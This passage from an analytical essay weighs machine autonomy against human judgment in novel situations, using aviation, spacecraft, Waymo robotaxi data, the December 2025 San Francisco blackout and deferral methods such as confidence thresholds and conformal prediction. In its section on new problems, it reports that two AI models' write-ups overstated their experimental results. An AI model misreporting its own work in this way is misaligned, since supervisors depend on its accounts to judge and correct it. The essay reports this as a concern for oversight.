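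Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, at an angle to the satellites that the designers hadn't allowed for. The situation was novel, and the machine wrongly reported an attack with high confidence. Petrov had no better sensor. He doubted the warning because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, the warning system was new, and ground radar didn't confirm the launches. The computer had no way to use the first two reasons, and the objection to autonomy relies on people noticing such things.

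Five years later, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* had better data and reached the wrong conclusion. Their ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. A crew member picked up a military identification signal and attributed it to the airliner, probably because his equipment was still set to receive signals from the airport. The crew then mistook the aircraft for a fighter and misread its altitude data. The Navy's inquiry suggested that they had unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit what they expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment". The captain had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

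Petrov and the *Vincennes* crew differed more in what they expected than in how long they had to think, since the difference in minutes was not very large. Petrov thought an attack out of nowhere was improbable, while the crew were already in a battle and had heard warnings about Iranian aircraft. Petrov could also doubt the alarm without doing anything irreversible, but if the crew doubted theirs, they had to hold fire while the aircraft came closer.

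Petrov's case is famous because he was right. An officer who dismissed a genuine warning for equally sensible reasons would be remembered for the mistake. The two incidents don't show how often people are right in such moments, but they do show that human judgment can correct a machine's error and can also introduce one when the machine is working properly.

### A spacecraft that ran itself

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control its Deep Space 1 probe. Conventional probes follow a timed list of commands from the ground. Remote Agent received goals, made its own plan, carried it out, and compared the probe's behavior with a model of its components to diagnose failures.

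Engineers tested Remote Agent by simulating faults. When an electronics unit seemed to fail, the program reactivated it. When a sensor gave false readings, the program identified the sensor as faulty and ignored it. When a thruster appeared to be stuck shut, the program switched to a steering method that didn't need that thruster. It had no advance information about when these faults would occur, and it handled them without help from Earth. Unlike Landman's pilots, it wasn't impaired by the lack of warning, because it had no expectations about what would happen.

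But the engineers had chosen faults that the model of the probe could represent. On the second day, the probe's main engine unexpectedly failed to shut down on schedule. Two of Remote Agent's tasks were each waiting for the other, so neither could continue. This deadlock required a coincidence of timing that had never occurred in ground testing. Remote Agent could diagnose a stuck thruster, but its model did not cover deadlocks in its own software. People on the ground noticed the problem, stopped the experiment and found the cause. Remote Agent met its remaining goals in a shorter run a few days later.

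Havelund, Lowry and colleagues (2000) report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that a mathematical check of one part of the program two years earlier had found an error closely resembling the fault that later occurred in space. The developers fixed that part, but a similar error remained in another part that nobody had checked this way, and the people who missed it were not under time pressure.

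The experiment fits a pattern found throughout the evidence. The machine was quicker and steadier with unexpected faults of a known kind, while people coped better with a fault outside the machine's model. But the engineers had hours to work on that fault, complete records, and a spacecraft in no immediate danger, and they might have been no help at all in a cockpit.

### What crash rates can show

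Robotaxis offer far more data than any of these cases. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles for Waymo, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, those rates amount to about 180 such crashes for Waymo and over 1,000 for human drivers. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

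Its human figure is adjusted upward by 32% because people don't report every minor crash to the police, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters. The independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covers fewer miles but also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, and Clubic puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%.

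Some of these figures concern surprises. According to El Español, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected of human drivers, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Many such crashes presumably begin when someone else does something unexpected and leaves no time to think. In the insurance institute's study, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than people do. The software has an obvious advantage here because it looks in every direction and isn't distracted by a phone.

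The Santa Monica collision shows that the verdict can depend on which human driver the car is compared with. Waymo said that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that in its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the car handled the surprise much better than a good driver would have. But Waymo's model starts the driver at the same place and speed as the car. A careful person might have slowed down earlier on seeing a school and double-parked cars, making the surprise less dangerous.

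Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another criticism, that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. This matters to someone choosing between a robotaxi and a modern car with a human driver, but it matters less to whether people handle surprises better than machines, because emergency braking is itself a machine's response to a surprise.

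The totals are less informative about rare and strange situations. If these cause 1% of human drivers' injury crashes, or about 0.04 per million miles, Waymo's cars could crash in them ten times as often as people, at about 0.38 per million miles. Their total would still be 0.67 if ordinary driving accounted for the other 0.29. At that 1% share, the cars can't crash in strange situations more than about 18 times as often as people, because such crashes would then make up their whole total. If the share is 10%, the limit is 1.8 times. Nobody seems to have measured the share, so an 82% reduction overall is compatible with the machine being better or much worse than people at handling strange situations.

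### Buses, floods and a towed truck

Waymo's recalls involved failures that a crash rate doesn't measure. The school-bus cases included no crashes, but Austin's school district documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that after the software update of November 2025, Waymo believed its cars did better than human drivers around school buses. That may have been true, since many drivers pass stopped buses. But those drivers are usually impatient or inattentive, and most would do it less after a fine, whereas the cars kept doing it after a correction meant to stop them.

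Waymo's flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) describes how floodwater in San Antonio swept an empty car into a creek, and suggests that the software was overcompensating for earlier versions that stopped in traffic for small puddles. If so, the developers replaced one error with another when they changed the threshold for stopping. A person can usually tell a puddle from a flood by looking at the kerb, the other cars or the depth of water around a signpost. But people still get this wrong, and the US National Weather Service says that more than half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water. We can't tell whether people or machines do worse without knowing how many flooded roads each encountered.

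The difference seems clear in one case. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle, because the car's software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup because it ran the same software. Each object was familiar but the combination was unusual, and most drivers would have seen at once that the pickup would follow the tow truck.

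Adding a person to the system doesn't necessarily add this kind of common sense. The remote worker in Novi wrongly answered a question that required only a correct reading of the scene, not ingenuity. Most people standing near the school bus would have answered it easily, so the error probably had more to do with viewing the scene remotely through cameras than with human judgment. The error still matters when deciding whether a robotaxi should ask for help, because the person who answers will normally be viewing the scene the same way.

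People also help when no car is waiting for their answer. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars behaved around construction sites. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* notes that federal data showed no freeway-construction incidents involving Waymo cars in Phoenix. Managers and engineers had recognized a weakness and had weeks to deal with it. People are much better suited to that kind of work than to answering a car's query in the middle of traffic.

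### New problems with time to think

General AI models have cast doubt on the usual assumption that, when there is plenty of time, machines can handle only what resembles their training and people can handle the rest. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day. Several of the model's answers were counted as wrong until errors were found in the human solutions.

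The model could not have looked up these answers, so the problems were new to it. But they were well defined, with a known goal and a single correct result. Epoch AI, a research group, set a more open-ended task in *Can AI Automate AI R&D Yet?*, also from October 2026. It asked two models to invent an AI training method that would match a recent human invention they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

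The two results come from different models and different tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison. But they suggest that there are different kinds of novelty, and that a model may do a calculation nobody has done before and still struggle to decide which of many possible ideas is worth pursuing. The overstatement also matters for autonomy, because a person supervising such a system would rely partly on the system's own account of how things were going.

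Epoch AI's test is also harsh because it compares two models with a human success chosen after the fact. Most human researchers who tried to improve training in the same period presumably didn't find that method either. A fair test would give human experts the same assignment, budget and deadline. Newer models did better, but they had already learned of the method and still didn't fully match it.

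Neither result applies much to a robotaxi or an aircraft. A model that solves a physics problem in an hour may be useless to a car with three seconds to react, and its skill with equations may not carry over to a flooded road. The results matter more for software agents, which often have time. The two results weaken the general claim that people cope better with anything new, but support the narrower claim that people cope better with open-ended problems where nobody has defined success.

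### A test that nobody seems to have run

Landman's design would suit a direct comparison between people and software. Researchers could write a set of strange situations, keep them secret from the participants and the software's developers, and give the participants and the software the same information and deadline. They would record late answers as well as wrong ones. The participants should be the people who would really be on duty, whether pilots at the controls or remote workers looking after several cars, because comparing the software with an ideal expert or a drunk driver would unfairly favor one side of the argument.

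Companies report crashes, but it would be more useful to know how often their cars properly handled a school bus, a flood or an emergency scene, and how often remote workers answered wrongly or late. Even the crash data are weak. David Harkey, the president of the insurance institute, says in Infobae's article that the current federal system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

A direct test would also run into a statistical problem. Each situation can surprise a pilot only once, and developers can train the next version of the software on it. Researchers could still get twenty largely separate attempts at the same situation by testing twenty pilots, but testing twenty copies of one program would give them little more than one. To learn as much about the machine, they would need something like twenty different surprises.

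## Whether it is safe to stop and wait for a person

If a machine can stop, do no harm while it stands still, and leave the decision to a person with time to think, we don't need to know whether people or machines handle surprises better. In the break-even rule, this is the case where *W*(*t*), the loss from waiting, is close to zero. Cars seem well suited to this approach because, unlike aircraft, they can stop almost anywhere. But stopping can cause problems when many cars do it at once, as hundreds did during a power failure in San Francisco on the evening of 20 December 2025.

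### Dark signals

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go, and the car stood still until the assistant answered. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller outages.

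According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had little trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers began to come late. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to their depots.

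The cars that waited were doing what Waymo had designed them to do. Turing remarked that stopping at contradictory traffic lights may seem safest but still cause difficulty later. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and blamed how the company managed its operations. That is fair to how the software drove, but the rule that a car waits until it gets an answer, however long that takes, is also a design choice. The first version of the office assistants named Friday had the same rule.

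### What the number 1,593 counts

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo at first refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, calling the figure a trade secret. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had logged 1,593 "stoppage events". The commission defines these as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help.

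Several accounts reported the number of stoppages as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. There were only about 800 in the area, and The Voice of San Francisco correctly explains that some of them stopped more than once. The average was nearly two stoppages per car.

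The figure is an imperfect measure of the disruption. It includes stops that Waymo attributes to ordinary congestion or to other drivers, and it leaves out stops shorter than two minutes. It also doesn't show how long the stops lasted. Even if each had lasted only two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours.

More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car. The county authority puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more, while a Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders retrieved two.

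### How the queue grew

As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars. The number on duty on the evening of the blackout may have been different.

Such an arrangement can break down when requests arrive faster than the assistants can handle them. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600 after ten minutes. A new request then waits over four minutes. If arrivals then drop to 100 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 40 a minute and takes another 15 minutes to clear.

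The same 70 people could handle 130 requests a minute with almost no queue. A company can therefore answer requests promptly for years and have little warning of how badly the system will perform when demand rises by half.

The size of the fleet limits the queue, because a waiting car sends no new request. With 829 cars and the same rates, no car would wait more than about six minutes, so much longer delays must have another cause. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests two. He has seen companies manage requests so poorly that delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would explain. He also noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that can't move until the one in front of it does.

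Companies can normally manage with few assistants because cars run into difficulties at different times. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of 829 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. About eight will need it at any moment, and 20 assistants will be enough more than 99.9% of the time. If a blackout puts 40% of the cars in difficulty, 332 will need help at once. The actual blackout also surprised human drivers all at once, and they caused jams too, but they did not all have to wait for the same 70 people.

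At a city hearing in March 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood criticized Waymo for relying on assistants in the Philippines during an emergency. Distance probably had little to do with the delays. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to reach a US center and 250 to reach one abroad, and the extra tenth of a second is trivial when the wait in the queue lasts minutes. Whether assistants abroad know American traffic rules well enough is a separate question.

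### An ambulance, a fire and a telephone

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments, identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six reported the Saturday before. Firefighters sent to the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. At another fire, a car blocked Grant Avenue and delayed a fire crew. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled car on the way. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

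Dispatchers waited in a second queue, for the telephone line that Waymo keeps for first responders. They called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company himself. At the hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper admitted that the company "did not perform well", as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports.

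The blackout also increased the harm that each blocked street could do. The city's emergency line received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more. An estimate of the harm from waiting based on an ordinary Saturday would have been far too low, because the blackout both stopped the cars and sent more ambulances and fire engines onto the streets. Waymo's low crash rates do not include any of this delay.

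Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The cars still had to get off the street or back to a depot through the same dark junctions, and some of Waymo's facilities had also lost power.

The company called the evening a novel challenge. SFMTA replied that widespread outages and earthquakes will happen, and that companies should be required to plan for them and rehearse with the city. The hotline had already failed on a smaller scale in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response. The December failure came from an unforeseen combination of dark signals, a cautious check and a limited number of people to carry it out, each of which was already known.

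An earthquake could be much worse than the outage. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake, and Cummings calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations. But more remote staff would not help if the wireless network failed, because the cars couldn't reach them.

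### Fewer questions

Waymo updated its cars to receive information about regional power outages, so that they cross dark traffic signals more decisively and request confirmation less often. The company also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about these signals. It told the city that it could now bring in more people during major incidents, but would not say how many.

The update makes sense because hundreds of cars were sending much the same request for the same reason, and one fact about the power supply helps to answer all of them. In the invented example, halving the requests from 200 to 100 a minute clears the queue without adding assistants. The disadvantage is that a car that no longer sends requests will make whatever mistakes the assistants used to catch.

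Outsiders can't tell how many mistakes that is. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies that answered his inquiry refused to disclose how often their cars receive remote help. Judging the check at dark signals also requires knowing how often the assistant told the car not to go. The check was worth very little if that almost never happened, but if it happened once in a thousand requests and prevented a serious crash, it could justify many ten-second waits, though perhaps not a blocked ambulance.

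The update covers power failures, but the next two surprises were a traffic jam and a flood. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, according to *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (KQED, 2026). Others stopped in travel lanes and trapped shuttle buses. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that cars idling in the jam ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours. On 18 November, at least five cars stopped on flooded streets. *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (Infobae, 2026) describes one passenger's car that stood at a flooded junction for half an hour before the company's operators managed to steer it remotely into the right-hand lane.

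Waymo handled the storms that followed differently. On 23 November it paused its Bay Area service before the rain arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Cars in a depot don't block anyone, and the main drawback is that people have to travel some other way. But this approach depends on having a forecast, which isn't available for events like a substation fire.

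### What California now requires

Since July 2026, California has required autonomous vehicle companies to have a person who understands the car's situation answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

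Remote staff may answer promptly and still be unable to move the car. The fire department's deputy chief of operations said at the March hearing that firefighters sometimes have to move stalled cars because remote staff can't. A law that the governor signed in September requires companies to have local technicians who can come to the scene and to notify local governments during systemwide failures. But most of its requirements take effect only in July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The law penalizes companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). A car that holds up an ambulance for 20 minutes would stay under that limit, although such a delay can easily be too long for the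 patient.

The new reporting rules have a similar gap. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must report an "immobilization" when a car stuck in a travel lane has to be retrieved or driven by a person, either on the scene or remotely. They must also report whether several of their cars were stuck at once. Companies would not have to report more than 96% of the stoppages in the blackout, because the cars eventually drove on. The queue for remote assistance could therefore get considerably longer without showing up in these reports.

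In August the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state, after staff had asked how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit operator had objected that the cars might block its trolleys, as they had blocked vehicles in San Francisco. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the objection as outside the scope of the review. In November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites.

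### Pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

The middle of a junction is a poor place for a car to stop and wait. When a car can't continue, it should reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", and Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard of safety. He thinks a system arguably belongs at Level 3, below the Level 4 that Waymo claims, if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull off the road if they can't reach a remote worker in time.

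Pulling over can also be far more dangerous than staying in place. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then moved again to get out of traffic and dragged her 20 feet. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to clear the lane.

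The California State Assembly paper reports that the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a person in the car, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi service.

Cruise gave its car two reasonable fallbacks, but the car used the wrong one because it had misclassified the collision. A human driver who had just hit somebody would normally get out and look. A designer could program the car not to move after any collision until a person has checked around it. That rule would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave a car blocking a busy lane even after a minor scrape.

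Stopping can also invite abuse. In 2023, activists found that they could disable driverless cars by placing a traffic cone on the hood. If a machine stops whenever it encounters something it can't interpret, anyone can stop it deliberately by creating such a situation.

### Safe mode, and when engineers disable it

Spacecraft engineers have relied on pauses for decades. When a probe detects a fault that it can't resolve, it usually enters safe mode. It stops its current program, switches off whatever it doesn't need, turns any solar panels towards the Sun, and waits for instructions from Earth. Far from any planet, it can often wait safely for days, because its path is predictable and there is nothing nearby to hit.

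NASA's New Horizons probe stopped and waited for engineers on 4 July 2015, ten days before it reached Pluto, after its main computer became overloaded. Signals took about four and a half hours each way. Engineers returned the probe to normal operation within about three days, but it missed some less important observations.

The same pause during the flyby would have wasted the visit. New Horizons was moving at about 31,000 mph, so it would have traveled about 280,000 miles between reporting a fault and receiving a reply, and it couldn't turn around. For the days around the encounter, engineers therefore set the probe to recover from any fault as well as it could and continue with its schedule instead of waiting for Earth.

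Engineers face the same problem when a probe has to fire its engine to enter orbit. In July 2016, NASA's Juno fired its engine for 35 minutes at Jupiter, while its signals took 48 minutes to reach Earth. The burn had been over for 13 minutes before anyone on Earth could know that it had begun. A person was certain to be late, so *m*, the chance of that in the formula for deadlines, was 1. Under that formula, the machine should then act if it has any chance of being right.

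Robotaxi designers can't copy this solution directly because they can't predict when an ambulance will turn into the street where a car has stopped. Mission planners can change the fallback in advance because they know months ahead when a pause would be disastrous.

### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. The fall was especially fast in a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index, traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Computer programs were rapidly selling the contract to one another while buyers withdrew. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped trading in it for five seconds. US regulators found in their report on the crash that selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers became more interested. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

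The five-second pause most likely helped by interrupting a chain of sales, each setting off more, while new buy orders came in. The benefit can't have come from careful human judgment, because five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is collapsing. This is a single case, and the price might have recovered anyway.

Many shares kept falling after the futures had steadied. The strange prices had caused many trading firms' systems to pause automatically, and people at those firms then had to decide whether it was safe to continue. Each firm was sensibly protecting itself, but together they removed so many buyers that a few shares briefly sold for a cent. The exchange's pause had stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, whereas the firms stopped buying while others could still sell.

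The robotaxis in San Francisco were in much the same position as those firms. Each car reduced its own risk of a crash by stopping, but it held up the ambulances and buses behind it. Unlike the most extreme trades, which the exchanges could cancel afterwards, these delays could not be undone.

### What makes a pause safe

The expected harm from a pause is the harm done in stopping, plus the harm per minute of waiting multiplied by the number of minutes. A pause is therefore safe under four conditions. The machine must be able to reach a state that stays safe without further decisions. Each minute in that state must do little harm, even in the circumstances that caused the pause. Enough people must be available to keep the wait short. Finally, the machines' difficulties must be largely independent, because a shared cause can stop many machines at once and leave too few people to respond.

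| Pause | Stable state | Low wait cost | Spare human capacity | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi at the Austin school bus | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the answer was wrong | Yes |
| Robotaxis at dark signals | Only while the battery lasts | No | No | No |
| New Horizons ten days before Pluto | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Horizons during the flyby | Yes | No | Yes, but too far away | Yes |
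| Futures trading in 2010 | Yes | Yes, for five seconds | Not needed | No, everyone stopped by design |

When all four conditions hold, the objection to autonomy is very strong, provided the person decides better than the machine. The futures market is an exception to the fourth condition. Stopping everyone together did little harm there because nobody needed trading to continue during those five seconds.

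The conditions can change within minutes, so a designer can't settle in advance whether they hold. But the company knows how long its queue is and could send the expected wait to every car. In the earlier novel case, where the machine errs 40% of the time, a person's answer was worth waiting up to 76 seconds for. With 200 requests a minute and 70 assistants, the total wait would pass 76 seconds in under two minutes. From then on, a car with an ordinary question should treat the junction as a four-way stop, or pull over before it gets there if it has room. Each car that does so also shortens the wait for the cars that need a person.

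## Whether a machine can recognise a new situation and ask in time

A car can take the expected wait for an answer into account only if it has detected that it needs to ask. Many people would let machines act alone in familiar situations and have them ask a person in all others, which works only if the machine can recognise when a situation is unfamiliar.

### A threshold for asking

The simplest method is a confidence threshold. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out when such a machine should decline to name a character. Suppose the machine's best answer is right with probability *r*, an error causes a loss *L*, and asking costs *A*, which includes the delay and the person's time. Answering has an expected loss of (1 − *r*)*L*, so under Chow's rule the machine should ask when

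*r* < 1 − *A*/*L*

If an error is four times as bad as asking a question, and the person asked never errs, the machine should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. If the person errs with probability *q*, the threshold drops by *q*, so it is 65% for a person who is wrong 10% of the time.

The rule needs a calibrated estimate of *r*, meaning that the machine is right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% sure. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same threshold for agents built on language models and prove that a systematic bias in the estimate always raises the expected loss. If a machine overestimates its chance of being right by 20 points and asks only when its estimate is below 75%, it will act alone even when its true chance is as low as 55%. At 55%, the expected loss from acting is 1.8 times that from asking.

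Researchers tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. Some prompts included a hint giving the accuracy of a simple rule in cases of that kind. GPT-5-mini passed on half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano passed on half when it was 91%. Without the hint, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

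Fine-tuning on worked examples taught a small Qwen model to apply the threshold correctly in all but one borderline case, even for a type of decision left out of its training. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the model made up its own figures and chose correctly only about 84% of the time, so estimating *r* is harder than applying the threshold.

### Measuring how unfamiliar something is

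A machine can be confident and wrong, as with the stop sign covered in stickers, because a confidence score only compares the available answers with each other. A novelty score instead compares the input with earlier inputs.

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built such a detector for drones and cars. A neural network turns each scene from normal operation into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, with 1 meaning the same direction. In the simplest version, the novelty score of a new scene *x* depends on its closest match among the stored scenes *e*₁, *e*₂, and so on:

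*s*(*x*) = −max cos(*x*, *e*ᵢ)

To set the alarm threshold, the designers score each stored scene against all the others and choose the value that 95% of the scores don't exceed. Suppose this is −0.80. A new scene whose closest match has a similarity of 0.93 scores −0.93 and passes, while one whose closest match has a similarity of 0.61 scores −0.61 and sets off the alarm. About 5% of routine scenes will also set it off, because about 5% of the stored scenes score above the threshold.

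Engineers can also train several models on the same data from different starting points and treat disagreement among them as a warning. But models that learned from the same examples may agree on a wrong answer. Instead of training several models, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave one language model 20 prompts containing different examples. In some scenarios none of the 20 answers was correct, so the method gave the correct action a probability of zero. The method also took 20 times as much computation as a single prompt.

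An unfamiliar scene can be harmless. In one of Sinha and colleagues' drone tests, a keyboard on the ground set off the alarm. In a driving simulator, a detector that worked directly on camera images gave false alarms in 5% of normal scenes when its stored scenes included the same routes. The rate rose to 57% when the stored scenes came only from other routes, because the detector was reacting to the scenery.

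A dangerous scene may also look familiar, which is worse. The school-bus scenes of autumn 2025 would probably have had low novelty scores, because the software was built to handle stopped buses. The fault was in how the software responded, and a detector that examines only the input can't find that kind of fault.

### Whether the person would do better

Chow's rule treats the person as equally reliable in every case. Since about 2018, researchers have developed a refinement called learning to defer, in which a system trains on records of the person's answers as well as the right ones. It learns where the person does better, and defers when

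P(person right) − P(machine right) > *A*/*L*

Suppose *A*/*L* is 0.25, which sets the threshold in Chow's rule at 75%, and the camera image is blurred. The machine reads such images correctly 70% of the time, and a remote worker 60%. Under Chow's rule, the machine asks the worker because 70% is below the threshold. A system that has learned about the worker's difficulty with blurred images doesn't ask, because the worker is more likely to be wrong than the machine is.

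To estimate how reliable a person is, the system needs many past cases that the person has answered. In a new kind of situation there are none, so the system has to extrapolate from familiar cases.

A machine can also defer partway through a task, and to another machine. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a method in which a weaker model keeps updating an estimate of whether it will succeed, and hands the task to a stronger model when doing so has the greater expected benefit. In simulations, the method failed when that estimate was badly calibrated.

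### A guarantee for familiar cases

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of candidate actions that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses, even if the model's confidence is not calibrated. Ren and colleagues used it to decide when a robot should ask for help.

Suppose the designers of a kitchen robot have nine practice cases with known answers, and want the set to contain the right action at least 80% of the time.

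1. They record the model's confidence in the right action in each case: 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.
2. They subtract each figure from 1, which gives 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. High scores belong to cases where the model gave the right action little weight.
3. They calculate (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, where *N* is the number of practice cases and *ε* is the miss rate they accept. Here it is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so they take the eighth-smallest score, 0.70.
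4. In a new case, the robot keeps every action in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the model's confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, both options remain and the robot asks which bowl the person meant. If the confidences are 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot puts it in the microwave.

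The 80% comes from ranking the scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine practice cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an eight in ten chance of being no higher than the eighth-smallest practice score, in which case the right action stays in the set.

This argument holds even with a bad model, but a bad model leads to more questions. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain answer letters regardless of content, the method still met its 85% target for planning. It needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

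In 50 trials, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. It completed 74% of the trials, just short of the 75% target, compared with 38% when it couldn't ask for help. But it asked at least once in 92% of the trials. The researchers had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot doing ordinary chores should ask less often.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases, including those in which the robot asks. Out of 100 cases, a robot could ask in 70, always with the right action in the set, and act alone in 30, getting 20 of them wrong, and still meet the 80% target. Judging how the robot acts unsupervised requires the error rate for those 30 cases, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

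The guarantee fails when new kinds of cases appear, because the argument about ranks assumes that future cases come from the same source as the practice cases. Suppose 2% of future cases are of a new kind, where the model assigns 0.95 confidence to a wrong action and 0.03 to the right one. The robot will get all of these wrong without asking for help. Its overall success rate will fall only from 80% to 78.4%, which its owner is unlikely to notice.

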